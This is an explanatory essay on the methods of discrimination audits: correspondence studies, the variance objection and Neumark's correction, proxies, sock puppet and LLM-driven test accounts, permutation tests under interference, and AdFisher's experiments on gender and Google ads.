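Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested language models on pairs of résumés in which one was known to be stronger. For each of 186 real job descriptions, they wrote a base résumé that met every requirement. They then removed some required qualifications to make a weaker version, or added some preferred ones to make a stronger version. The stronger résumé has every qualification in the weaker one and more, so a model that chooses the weaker one has made a mistake.

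To test whether the same models treated demographic groups differently, researchers reworded copies of a base résumé and attached different demographic signals. A good screener should decline to choose between these copies or, if it has to choose, pick each group about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked the better candidate in 96% of the pairs where one was more qualified. But when the candidates were equally qualified, the tested models did not reliably abstain, and some selected demographic groups at different rates. The equally qualified pairs are less realistic, since real applicants usually each have something that the other lacks.

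Researchers must also decide what to average Y(1) − Y(0) over. Most audits sample employers or advertisements. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, objected that this describes the average firm, whereas discrimination in the market depends on the marginal firm, the last employer that minority workers need in order to find jobs. A biased employer does minority workers little harm if few of them apply there. The National Research Council accepts an average over applicants as a valid alternative, though one with limitations.

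### Equal treatment and unequal results

A system can treat matched test items identically and produce unequal results for real people. Suppose the letting agency's software ignores birth years but ranks enquiries from a phone app above those that arrive by e-mail. It invites 70% of app users and 40% of e-mail users. Among real enquirers, 80% of younger people use the app, compared with 30% of older people, so the agency invites 64% of younger people and 49% of older people. An audit team that sends all its letters by e-mail would find an invitation rate of 40% at both ages.

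The app here is a proxy for age, meaning a feature that the software uses and that correlates with age. The team missed it because their letters differed only in birth year. Matching test items removes accidental differences between them, but it also removes any difference through which the harm occurs.

The team could solve this problem by randomizing the channel as well as the birth year. It would find that birth year has no effect and that using the app raises the invitation rate by 30 percentage points. Younger people are 50 points more likely to use the app, which explains the 15-point gap (0.5 × 30). The experiment measures the effect of the proxy, but the team would need records or a survey to find out who uses the app.

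Sometimes the proxy itself results from earlier discrimination. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, give the example of criminal records. If the police discriminate by race, equally qualified applicants of different races will have different records, and an employer with a race-neutral rule against hiring people with records will reject more applicants from the group the police discriminate against. Pager gave her Black and white testers the same invented record, so her experiment could not have measured this effect.

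In the version of *Systemic Discrimination* published in 2025, Bohren and colleagues propose an "iterated audit", which tracks how discrimination in one decision affects the next. Their first field experiment covers several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, which made it harder for those workers to gain the experience that later employers valued highly. An ordinary correspondence study gives both applicants the same work history, so it measures only discrimination in the last decision.

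American lawyers have separate terms for these problems. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group and the organisation cannot justify it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) credits Kim (2017) and Barocas and Selbst (2016) with showing how a hiring algorithm that is neutral on its face can still create legal liability for disparate impact. European Union law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination, which seem to correspond to the American pair, according to Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*

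When matched items differ only in a randomized signal, a difference in their outcomes is good evidence of disparate treatment. The presence or absence of such a difference is weak evidence about disparate impact. The agency that favours app users would pass an ordinary audit study, so an older enquirer who wanted to challenge it would do better to ask for its records.

### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

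In a 1993 chapter, Heckman and Siegelman objected that testers were badly matched. That objection became much weaker once researchers sent letters instead of people. They also raised another objection, which applies even when the letters match perfectly.

Heckman restated it in 1998, when he also disputed how much discrimination the live tests had found. Employers treated the two men alike in 75% of the Urban Institute's 241 audits in Washington and 86% of its 197 audits in Chicago. He concluded that "only a zealot can see evidence in these data of pervasive discrimination". But most of that equal treatment was employers rejecting both men. At least one man got a job in 100 of the Washington audits. Only the white tester got one in 46 of these, and only the Black tester in 14.

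The objection concerns what a résumé leaves out. Let x be the value of the qualifications on paper and u the value of everything else, such as reliability, which the employer can judge only by impression. The employer calls an applicant back when x + u exceeds a threshold c. The researchers give every applicant the same x. Suppose that employers apply the same threshold to groups A and B, and that u averages zero in both. By the usual standards, this is an ideal study of employers who do not discriminate.

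Now suppose that u follows a bell curve in both groups but varies more in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.25 in group B. The callback rate is the chance that u exceeds c − x, or 1 − Φ((c − x)/σ), where σ is the group's standard deviation and Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t.

If the résumé falls one unit short of the threshold (c − x = 1), an applicant gets a callback only if u is at least one unit above average. That is one standard deviation in group A but only 0.8 in group B, so the callback rates are about 16% and 21%. If the résumé is one unit above the threshold, an applicant is rejected only if u is more than one unit below average. This happens more often in group B, so the callback rates are about 84% in group A and 79% in group B.

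| c − x | Group A | Group B, same threshold | Group B, threshold 0.25 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 34% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| −1 | 84% | 79% | 73% |

Researchers who sent weak résumés would conclude that employers discriminate against group A, and researchers who sent strong ones would conclude that they discriminate against group B. An audit can also miss real discrimination. In the last column, employers demand an extra 0.25 from group B, yet both groups have a callback rate of 16% at c − x = 1.

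In this model, a callback rate below 50% in group A means x is below the threshold. Most employment studies have rates well below that, so the more variable group would have the advantage. It is uncertain which group that is. Economists have often assumed that employers face more uncertainty about Black applicants, in which case the studies understate discrimination. Heckman suggested that the audit results would fit the opposite assumption, that white applicants vary more. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, replies that nobody has established how variation differs between the groups or how the test résumés compare with those of real applicants.

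E[Y(1) − Y(0)] is correct despite the objection. In the first row of the table, changing the signal from A to B does raise the callback rate by five points. But the researchers cannot conclude that employers undervalue group A or hold it to a higher standard. Economists usually distinguish between employers who dislike a group and employers who assume that its members are less productive on average, and call the second kind of discrimination statistical. Both kinds are illegal in the United States, and a correspondence study measures their combined effect. Heckman and Siegelman's employers do neither, and treat the groups differently only because they expect one to vary more.

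Neumark gives two reasons for leaving this kind of difference out of an estimate of discrimination. He knows of no legal literature that treats assumptions about variation as discriminatory. He also regards the effect as largely an artefact of the study, because researchers give all their applicants similar qualifications, while real applicants' qualifications vary widely. The first reason is weaker, because under the US regulation that Neumark and Rich quote, employers should judge individuals by their own capacities and not by "any characteristics generally attributed to the group". Read literally, that covers beliefs about a group's variation as well as its average.

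### Neumark's correction

Neumark's solution is to send résumés of different quality. If traits that a résumé doesn't show vary more in one group, improving the résumé will have a smaller effect on that group's chances of a callback.

In the table above, group A's callback rates of 16% and 31% correspond to points 1 and 0.5 standard deviations below the threshold, so the better résumé moves the applicant up by 0.5. Group B has the same threshold, and its rates of 21% and 34% correspond to 0.8 and 0.4, so the better résumé moves the applicant up by only 0.4. Dividing 0.5 by 0.4 gives 1.25, the ratio of group B's standard deviation to group A's. Multiplying group B's distances by 1.25 gives 1 and 0.5, the same as group A's, so employers are not penalising group B.

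In the last column, 16% and 27% correspond to distances of 1 and 0.6. The ratio is again 1.25, but the corrected distances are 1.25 and 0.75. Both are further from the threshold than in group A by 0.25, which is the hidden penalty. With real data, Neumark estimates the ratio and the penalty together using a heteroskedastic probit, a model that allows the variation to differ between groups.

The method assumes that employers decide by a threshold and that the unseen part follows a known distribution, here the bell curve. It also assumes that some of the qualifications researchers vary affect callbacks, and that employers value those qualifications equally in both groups of applicants. Researchers can partly test this last assumption when they vary several qualifications, because a difference in variation alone would shrink the effects of all the qualifications by the same proportion.

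But an employer who discounted every qualification on a Black applicant's résumé by a fifth would produce that pattern too. The test would not detect this, and the correction would misclassify the discrimination as extra variation. Neumark acknowledges that passing the test does not rule out such alternatives, though he thinks this one unlikely when a study varies many qualifications. In one set of simulations where he violated the assumption, the estimate of discrimination had the wrong size but the right sign.

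Neumark applied the correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, in which better résumés had helped white-sounding names more than Black-sounding ones. They had taken this as a sign that Black applicants gain less from improving their skills. Neumark estimated that the unseen part varied 15% to 37% more for Black-sounding names, although he could not rule out equal variation. The callback gap was about 3 percentage points in the simple comparison. After the correction, the estimated effect of employers valuing Black applicants less was between 5.4 and 8.6 points, with a standard error of about 4. On these figures, the original study understated discrimination, but the corrected estimates are much less precise.

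Results from other studies were less robust to the correction. Neumark and Rich counted more than 80 field experiments on discrimination in jobs and housing since 2000, but only ten had the varied qualifications that the correction requires. The four housing studies still showed discrimination after the correction. In the six employment studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

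That summary needs care because the correction affected each study differently. In a Swedish study, the penalty for Middle Eastern applicants barely changed, from 9.5 points to 10.2. In a Belgian study, an 8-point penalty for Turkish applicants became a 4-point advantage, but with a standard error of nearly 7 points. The penalty for Pakistani applicants in Canada stayed at about 7 or 8 points and lost significance only because the correction made the estimate less precise. In Malaysia, a 15-point penalty for Malay applicants became a 24-point advantage, but that result depends on an estimate that the unseen part varied nine times as much among Chinese applicants as among Malay applicants. Such an extreme ratio suggests that the model fits the Malaysian data badly. The correction is a good reason to vary qualifications in future studies, but it does not show that half of the earlier findings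 were false.

### Software that reads only the file

Neumark points out that the model is hard to apply to letters. An employer who sees only the letter never observes u, the applicant's unseen qualities, so employers who receive identical letters should all make the same decision. He explains why their decisions differ by supposing that these qualities matter more at some firms than at others, or that employers guess at them and make mistakes.

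Neither explanation is possible if a program reads only the file and always gives the same file the same score. Researchers who can submit files directly can enter the same one twice, changing only the name, and observe both Y(0) and Y(1). Any difference between the two scores comes from the program's use of the name, so Heckman and Siegelman's objection no longer casts doubt on its cause.

The qualifications in the test files still affect whether an audit detects discrimination. Suppose a program scores applicants out of 100, takes two points off for certain names, and passes everyone with at least 70. The name changes the outcome only for applicants who would otherwise score at least 70 but less than 72. A team that sent only excellent or very weak résumés would therefore find no discrimination.

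A program can also learn the pattern in the table from its training data. If developers train it to predict which applicants will exceed a performance standard, and past performance varied more in group B, it may favour group B among weak candidates and group A among strong ones. The program would then really treat the groups unequally, but which group it favoured in the study would depend on the résumés the researchers sent.

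Many working systems do not simply apply a fixed rule to the contents of a file. A language model may give different answers to the same file, so researchers have to submit each version repeatedly to estimate its success rate. An advertising platform may consider an account's age or payment history as well as the ad. A recruiter who reviews a program's shortlist also forms impressions of what the files leave out, and those impressions can influence the decision.

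Neumark and Rich note that the bias from unequal variation would disappear if the test applicants' qualifications followed the same distribution as the real applicants'. Researchers rarely know that distribution. When they audit software that accepts thousands of files, they can instead test the whole range of qualifications and report the difference in treatment at each level.

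## Testers, accounts and test materials

To test a system on a wide range of cases, a team needs testers who can plausibly present them. The choice of testers largely determines which attributes the team can vary and how closely its test items resemble the cases the system handles every day.

### Who sends the test items

Volunteers with their own accounts are ordinary users, so their behaviour is realistic. But Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) note in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that volunteers are expensive to recruit and that researchers cannot fully observe their habits or what they have already seen online. Researchers also cannot vary a volunteer's traits separately from their behaviour. If a 60-year-old and a 25-year-old see different posts, the platform may be responding to their ages or to what each of them clicks on.

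A fictitious job applicant avoids this problem because a written application contains only what the researchers put in it. But a social media account has to keep acting for days, and its reactions to each post influence the next recommendations. Researchers therefore write scripts for their sock puppets. Some puppets follow a chosen list of accounts and then only scroll, while others work through a fixed sequence of actions. Scripts are cheap to run, but the puppets behave repetitively. The scripts also tend to differ by type of user. A "young" puppet, for example, watches what young people supposedly watch, so age and behaviour again change together.

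In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of sock puppet accounts on TikTok. In each pair, one account posed as a minor and the other as an adult with the same interests, gender and location. They analysed 7,095 videos, but these came from only three pairs, so an oddity in one account could affect a large part of the data.

Morosini and colleagues replaced the script with a language model, GPT-4o. They gave it a persona, a short description of someone's demographic traits and politics, and for each post on X it chose to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. Many accounts shared each persona. They differed in one attribute that X could see or infer: age, gender or location. If π is the persona, s₀ and s₁ are two values of the signal, and Y is some measure of what the feed shows, the estimand is

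E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π].

This is the effect of changing the signal while the rule for the account's behaviour stays the same. Morosini and colleagues argue that the persona need not imitate a human perfectly, because any constant bias in the model cancels out when both accounts share it. That seems right for the comparison, but the result may not carry over to real users. The accounts opened the replies to 57% of the posts they saw and followed an author only 13 times in about 243,000 decisions, which seems far from how most people use X. A platform might respond differently to a birth date on such an account than on a real user's.

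Researchers use advertiser accounts to test how a platform treats advertisers. They can write the ads and choose the audience, but each account is also tied to an owner, a bank and a country. For their audit of political ad rules, Matias and colleagues had seven real people each open advertiser accounts. Some posed as foreign advertisers and differed from the others in browser language, internet address, bank and currency. The audit could test the combined effect of these differences, but not the effect of a single one, such as currency.

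| Tester | Cost | Control | Realism | What researchers can vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live volunteer | High | Low | High | What the person submits; personal traits only by recruiting different people |
| Fictitious applicant | Low | High | Good on paper, but cannot attend an interview | Anything an application can state or suggest |
| Scripted sock puppet | Low | High | Limited by repetitive behaviour | Profile details and viewing history |
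| Advertiser account | Moderate, since each ad costs money | High over the ads, lower over the account | High if a real person owns it | Text, image and audience; country and currency with more effort |
| Account driven by a language model | Moderate | High over the profile, indirect over behaviour | More varied than a script, but not necessarily human | Profile details, with the persona held constant |

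### What a signal conveys

Names signal race less precisely than a birth date on a registration form signals age, and not every employer will infer the intended race from a name. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found 89 correspondence studies that had used names to signal race. Fewer than one in five had tested beforehand which race people inferred from the names.

Gaddis then asked 7,881 people in an online survey which race or ethnicity they associated with various names. He chose the names from New York birth records, which also showed the mothers' education. About 92% of children named DaQuan and of those named Jabari had Black mothers, but 13% of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 57% of the Jabaris' mothers. Respondents recognised 92% of the Black names most typical of less educated mothers, but 60% of those most typical of educated mothers.

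Discrimination looks smaller in an audit when people miss the signal of identity. Suppose employers call back applicants they believe to be Black 10 percentage points less often than everyone else, and never mistake a white applicant for a Black one. An audit using names that 92% of employers recognise as Black would find a gap of about 9 points, while one using names that 60% recognise would find a gap of 6 points. Rose (2023) calls the difference in race that people perceive the racial "first stage", and urges researchers to measure it.

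Weak signals of race may explain some conflicting results. Gaddis describes three audits of for-profit college credentials that ran at about the same time, in many of the same cities, but produced conflicting findings about racial discrimination. One team gave its Black applicants generic or typically white first names with typically Black surnames, and found no racial discrimination. In Gaddis's survey, 68% of respondents assumed people with such names were white.

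Names chosen to signal race can also signal social class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, ran five surveys with 11,530 respondents and 1,000 names. On average, respondents assumed that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with white names. Telling respondents that the person had a state university degree did not remove the gap in perceived class between Black and white names. An Ivy League degree narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it.

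These two sets of findings present a problem for researchers, since the names that most clearly signal that an applicant is Black may also most strongly suggest that the applicant is poor. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers in their study inferred social class from names. Crabtree and colleagues also warn that their surveys prompted people to think about class, while employers receive no such prompt. The problem is probably smaller for a résumé, which lists schools and jobs, than for a short enquiry about a flat, where the name may be the only clue to the sender's background.

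Results can also depend on whether test materials show ethnicity in a photograph or a written label. In *Labels vs. Pictures*, Abrajano, Elmendorf and Quinn (2018) asked white Americans to choose between a Latino and a white candidate in six hypothetical elections. Some saw the candidates' ethnicity as a written label, and others saw photographs. The researchers had expected photographs to hurt the Latino candidates more, but these candidates did significantly worse with the label. Both groups saw the same ethnically identifiable names, so the difference came from the use of a label or a photograph.

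The photographs also had to be comparable. If researchers match photographs by how attractive or serious raters think the people look, and the raters hold stereotypes about a minority, the matched set will include only exceptional members of that minority. Abrajano and colleagues used portraits of serving state legislators and had an average of 37 people rate each one for age, ethnicity and quality as a campaign photograph.

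Researchers usually check a signal by showing it to people like the decision-makers and asking what they infer from it, including things the researchers did not intend. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides names already tested this way. Researchers cannot question a platform's software like this. Morosini and colleagues signalled gender through the display name, but with only black-box access they could not confirm that X infers gender from it. If the name has no effect, X may be ignoring gender or may never have detected it. Datta and his co-authors avoided this uncertainty by changing Google's own gender setting.

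Browsing and viewing histories are even harder to interpret. They reveal interests, from which a platform may guess a user's age, sex or politics. Researchers have to build a history over many sessions, and the platform's own recommendations partly determine what goes into it.

### Race as a bundle of sticks

Even a perfectly clear signal of a trait differs from the trait itself. Researchers cannot assign race, and much of what they might hold constant, such as schooling or income, is partly a result of race. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) proposed studying the effect of perceived traits instead of actual ones.

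Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, describe race as made up of many elements, some of which researchers can change. They recommend two kinds of study. One exposes decision-makers to a racial cue, as a correspondence study does. The other compares members of the same group who differ in one element, such as skin tone. Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, a lecture on the paper, advise researchers to choose an element that is relevant to the research question and can be varied.

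On this view, Bertrand and Mullainathan measured what happens when an employer sees a Black-sounding name on an otherwise unchanged résumé. The result includes the effect of anything the employer infers from the name, perhaps class, but not the effects of race on the applicant's schooling, neighbourhood and earlier jobs. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes a similar idea from the philosopher Naftali Weinberger. Race influences which names parents choose, so changing the name shows only the effect of race that passes through the name.

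Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, object that the traits associated with race are part of what makes a racial category. They imagine a prosecutor reading the files of a Black man and a white man, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor would expect to see the Black man there and be surprised to see the white man. The two files therefore differ in more than race, even though the neighbourhood is the same.

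Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, replies that researchers can estimate either kind of effect from one experiment. The "all-else-equal effect" is the difference in outcomes between the groups when both have the same mix of other traits. The "all-else-within-race effect" is the difference when each group has its own typical mix.

The letting agency whose software favours enquiries from a phone app shows the same difference for age. Age has no effect when the channel is held constant, but the 15-point gap returns when the results are weighted by each age group's usual mix of app and e-mail users.

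A study's finding can depend on whether it estimates the within-race effect or the effect of race with all else equal. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found that Hispanic voters favoured a Hispanic candidate by the first measure but showed no such preference by the second. He also discusses a French study that compared a Muslim and a Christian job applicant, both of Senegalese origin. This isolated religion, but French public debate is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and the study tested neither group.

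Which effect to estimate depends on the purpose. Researchers should hold everything else constant to learn whether a program uses a name, but they need a group's typical mix of traits to learn how that group fares. They can reweight their results to match that mix, but only for the traits they varied.

### How many things to vary

Suppose the team varies the enquirer's age, sex, income, type of job and channel, with two values for each. This makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or cells, and 20 letters per cell come to 640 letters. Each additional two-valued variable doubles the number of cells, so ten variables would make 1,024 cells and require 20,480 letters.

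With the larger design, the team can still estimate the average effect of age by comparing all 320 letters from older people with all 320 from younger people. If invitation rates are around 50%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. But to estimate the effect of age among low-paid women in temporary jobs who write by e-mail, the team has only 20 letters for each age group, and the margin grows to about 31 points.

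Matias and colleagues describe a trade-off between a study's complexity and its external validity, meaning how well the findings hold outside the experiment. A study with few variables needs fewer cases but may miss the kind of case where the system fails. Results apply only to the kinds of testers and test items in the sample. Pager's testers were all men, for example, so her study could not show how employers treat women with a criminal record.

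Adding variables does not always make a study more realistic. Combining attributes at random can produce a 68-year-old applying for a first job after school, and a recruiter might reject or remember the application because it is strange. Abrajano and colleagues had a different problem when they randomized every attribute of their candidates in early tests. One candidate was often so much stronger than the other that ethnicity made little difference. They then chose six pairs of candidates, matched to be about equally appealing, and varied only ethnicity within each pair. This made the estimate more precise but limited it to close contests.

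### Templates and generated text

Researchers have to write an item for every cell of the experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan edited real résumés, and researchers studying censorship in China adapted real news stories. Matias and colleagues note that neither study used more than two binary variables, probably because finding and adapting the material took so much work.

A template reduces the labour because a program can fill the blanks in a standard text from public data. The software used by Matias and colleagues filled them with candidates' surnames and the names of parks and parades. Most of the text stays the same, but the entries may differ in more than the intended attribute. In that audit, the left-leaning civic ads promoted national parks and the right-leaning ones promoted military parades, so the ads differed in subject as well as political leaning.

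Language models can write more varied and natural test items, but they also create more ways for two versions of an item to differ. A model asked to rewrite a résumé for an older woman might also make her sound less ambitious. A lower score could then result from the changed description of her work instead of her age or sex.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of them at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, try to prevent this by generating résumés in two steps (*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, 2026). A language model first writes a résumé without demographic signals, then adds one signal at a time, with instructions to leave the qualifications unchanged. In their example, each of 100 invented candidates has a neutral résumé and nine altered ones. If a language model also does the ranking, they recommend using one from a different family, since a model may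 prefer text in its own style.

A model may change the qualifications even when instructed to preserve them. Researchers can check for this by deleting the signal from both versions and comparing what remains. The two texts should be identical if they came from a template. If a model generated them, people who do not know which version is which can judge whether the qualifications still look equal.

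### When accounts disappear

Platforms may suspend accounts they judge to be inauthentic, or show them different content. Suspensions reduce the sample and can also bias the comparison if the groups lose different kinds of accounts.

Suppose a team runs 100 accounts that display a younger age and 100 that display an older one. Half of each group is very active and sees gambling ads in 30% of its feed, while the less active half sees them in 10%. Age doesn't affect which ads an account sees, so both groups average 20%. The platform then suspends 40 of the 50 active older accounts and none of the others. The remaining older accounts average (10 × 30 + 50 × 10) / 60, or about 13%. The team would wrongly conclude that the platform shows fewer gambling ads to older people. But it would have good evidence that the platform suspends older accounts more often, because the team assigned the ages at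 random before any account was suspended.

Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts, but only 826 passed the checks at registration. Those accounts were active for 13 days on average, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers disregarded the failed registrations because they considered accounts with the same persona and condition interchangeable.

The experiment planned 280 accounts for each condition, but only 219 were opened in the baseline group and 191 in the group with a changed location. Chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those among the four groups about 6% of the time. Accounts in the same condition also had different names, birth dates and internet addresses, so X may have filtered out some of the signals that the experiment was meant to test.

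Some teams use real people, partly for this reason and partly because of the legal limits on false accounts. Long-time users also avoid another weakness of new sock puppets, which is that a platform may rely more on an account's profile when the account has little history. But real testers put their own accounts and privacy at risk. Matias and colleagues planned to have their testers get the platforms' authorization to run election ads, but dropped the idea when they realised that the public ad archives would reveal the testers' identities.

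## Random assignment and statistical tests when test accounts affect one another

The calculation for the letting agency counted 400 letters as 400 separate pieces of evidence, which is sound only if the reply to one letter does not affect the reply to another. Accounts on a large platform rarely meet this condition, because they compete for the same ads and the same advertisers' budgets. Statisticians call it interference when the treatment of one test account changes what happens to another.

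### Why ordinary tests raise false alarms

In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) checked for interference between browsers that were shown Google's ads. They had an automated browser visit websites about cars and then collect ads from the Times of India's site. In half of the rounds, chosen at random, seven other browsers collected ads from the same page at the same time. In all four runs of the experiment, the browsers that ran alone collected a wider range of ads. In the first run, they collected 37 different ads, compared with 25 for the browsers that ran alongside others.

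The same ads also tend to appear close together in time. When two browsers reloaded a Chicago Tribune page 200 times at one-minute intervals, each received one set of ads for a while and then switched to another. A browser that has just received a car ad is therefore likely to receive more car ads, regardless of what the researcher is testing.

The chi-squared test, a standard way to compare counts in a table, can be badly wrong on such data because it requires independent observations. Tschantz and colleagues ran 20 experiments in which two groups of five browsers did exactly the same thing, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. At the usual 5% threshold, a test should give about one false alarm in 20 experiments. The chi-squared test, which counted every ad as a separate observation, gave 12 false alarms, while three tests that compared whole browsers gave one each.

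Platforms have similar trouble with their own experiments. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) describes an experiment in which a platform randomly assigned content creators to a treatment group or a control group. The groups matched at the start, but the content that reached viewers from each group differed by 7% to 9% on four characteristics that predict the outcome.

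### Identical accounts as a measure of noise

Even two identical accounts may see different results. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper, lists several reasons. A search engine constantly updates its index, its data centres hold slightly different copies, and it runs experiments on some users. An auditor who compares one man's results with one woman's would mistake the resulting differences for personalization.

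To separate personalization from noise, the researchers ran a duplicate of one account. When testing the effect of gender, they created a male account, a female account, an account marked "other", and a second female account identical to the first. All four entered the same 120 searches at the same moments every day for 30 days, from neighbouring internet addresses. Any difference between the two female accounts had to be noise, so the researchers counted a difference between the male and female accounts as personalization only if it was larger.

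The noise was mostly in the order of the results. In a pilot, two identical browsers received almost exactly the same links, but the average score for how well their rankings agreed was 0.88, where 1 means the same order. The researchers then compared 200 real Google users with pairs of fresh control accounts that ran each search at the same time. On average, 11.7% of the users' results differed beyond the noise between the controls, compared with 15.8% on Bing. Among the traits the researchers tested with their own accounts on Google in 2012 and 2013, only location and being logged in had a measurable effect, while gender, age and search history had none.

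A duplicate account shows how large the noise is, but it cannot rule out a quirk that affects only one account. Hannák and colleagues rented 22 machines in an Amazon data centre in Virginia and found that Google mistook 9 of them for machines in Britain and sent them British results. If the male account had run on one of those nine and both female accounts on two of the other 13, the female accounts would have matched each other and the team might have reported an effect of gender. Random assignment of many accounts makes such a coincidence unlikely, and a statistical test can measure how often chance assignment alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

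### A permutation test by hand

Tschantz and colleagues recommend the permutation test, which reshuffles the treatment labels to see how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large as the one observed. In a hypothetical example, a team starts eight browser agents, which are automated browsers that each pose as a separate user. The team randomly sets four to male and four to female in Google's ad settings, then counts the ads for high-paying jobs that each agent receives.

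| Agent | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Male | Female | Male | Male | Female | Male | Female | Female |
| Job ads seen | 9 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The male agents saw 26 of these ads and the female agents saw 11. If the setting had no effect on anything, agent A would have seen nine ads under either label, and the other agents' counts would also have stayed the same. The four male agents were chosen at random, and there are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 equally likely ways to choose them.

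The team finds that two of the 70 possible assignments give the "male" group at least 26 ads. These are the actual assignment and the one with B in place of D, which gives 27. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the setting has no effect, is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029. If the four male agents had had the four highest counts, the p-value would have been 1/70, or about 0.014, the smallest value this test can give with eight agents.

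This test is one-sided because it counts only gaps in the men's favour. A team that would have been just as interested in a gap in the women's favour must count those too. Two assignments give an equally large gap in that direction, so the p-value rises to 4/70, or 0.057, which is above the 5% threshold.

An experiment with too few agents can't produce a significant result in such a test. An earlier study of Google's ads by Guha and colleagues used three browsers, two of them identical. Tschantz and colleagues point out that three browsers can be put in only six orders, so the p-value could never fall below one in six. Ten agents in two equal groups can be assigned in 252 ways, which allows a much lower p-value. A team can simulate its experiment beforehand to see how many agents it needs.

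None of this requires the agents to be independent. Agent A may have seen nine ads partly because it loaded the page just before H did and used up an advertiser's budget. If the setting has no effect on anything, the same thing would have happened with the labels swapped. *Exact P-values for Network Interference* (Athey, Eckles and Imbens, 2015) calls this hypothesis of no effect "sharp", meaning that it fixes every unit's outcome under every possible assignment.

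Suppose an advertiser can pay for 60 showings and the platform offers the ad to men first. With five male and five female agents, each male agent sees the ad ten times and each female agent sees it twice, a gap of eight. If all ten agents were male, or all ten were female, each would see it six times. A permutation test would correctly detect that the setting matters, but the gap of eight exists only while male and female agents compete for the ad. Each agent's outcome depends on all ten settings, Y(z₁, …, z₁₀), and not just on its own.

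A team might want to test for interference, meaning whether other accounts' settings affect an account, when the account's own setting may also matter. The hypothesis of no interference isn't sharp, because it doesn't specify what an account would have seen if its own setting had been different. Athey and colleagues solve this problem by choosing some "focal" accounts and measuring outcomes only for those. They keep the focal accounts' settings fixed and reshuffle the others'. If the others' settings don't matter, the focal accounts' outcomes should be the same under every reshuffle, so the usual calculation works.

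### Blocks, classifiers and AdFisher

Datta and colleagues built this method into a program called AdFisher. Their computer could run only ten browsers at a time, and the ads changed from hour to hour. Pooling browsers from different days could have hidden a small effect behind these changes, so they used blocking, which means randomizing within groups of near-identical units and comparing only inside each group.

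Each block consisted of ten browsers on the same machine, with no history or cookies. AdFisher randomly assigned five to one treatment and five to the other. All ten finished their assigned visits before any began to collect ads, so neither group started collecting earlier. The program then closed the browsers and began another block.

The permutation test must shuffle labels only within blocks. If the eight agents in the example had run as two blocks of four, with two men and two women in each, each block would allow six assignments, and the two together would allow 6 × 6 = 36. The test must exclude the other 34 of the original 70 assignments because they could not have occurred.

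The choice of what to count can also determine whether an experiment detects an effect. Tschantz and colleagues ran 20 experiments in which half the browsers had visited car websites. None of the 20 results was significant when they counted the browsers that saw any ad with a car-related keyword, but 18 were when they counted the ads with such keywords.

An auditor who doesn't know what difference to expect can't choose keywords in advance. AdFisher therefore trained a classifier, a program that learns to predict an agent's group from the titles and web addresses of its ads. In a typical experiment with 100 blocks, the classifier learned from the first 900 agents and then predicted the groups of the last 100. If the treatment had no effect, it should have been right about half the time. The classifier could search thousands of patterns in the first 900 agents, but the researchers tested only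 its accuracy on the last 100, so a chance pattern in the training data could not produce a false finding.

Those last 100 agents made up ten blocks. Each block had 252 possible assignments, for a total of about 10²⁴ combinations. That was too many to list, so AdFisher drew a million at random and counted how many gave a score at least as high as the classifier's real one.

### The gender experiments

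In five experiments in 2014, Datta and colleagues set half the agents to male and half to female. In four of them, the agents then visited the 100 most popular employment websites before collecting ads.

| Month | Visits before collecting ads | Ads collected from | Classifier accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | None | Times of India | 48% | 0.77 |
| May | Job sites | Times of India | 93% | 0.0000053 |
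| July | Job sites | Times of India | 55% | 0.20 |
| July | Job sites | The Guardian | 57% | 0.12 |
| July | Job sites and ten popular US sites | Times of India | 56% | 0.14 |

In the May experiment with job sites, the two ads that most strongly indicated a male agent were from a career coaching service for jobs paying "$200k+". The simulated men saw these ads 1,852 times and the simulated women 318 times. One of the ads appeared to 402 of the 500 men and 60 of the 500 women.

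The three July experiments were inconclusive. In the exact repeat of the May experiment, the coaching service's ads were shown only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 showings went to men, but the researchers considered that too few to establish significance.

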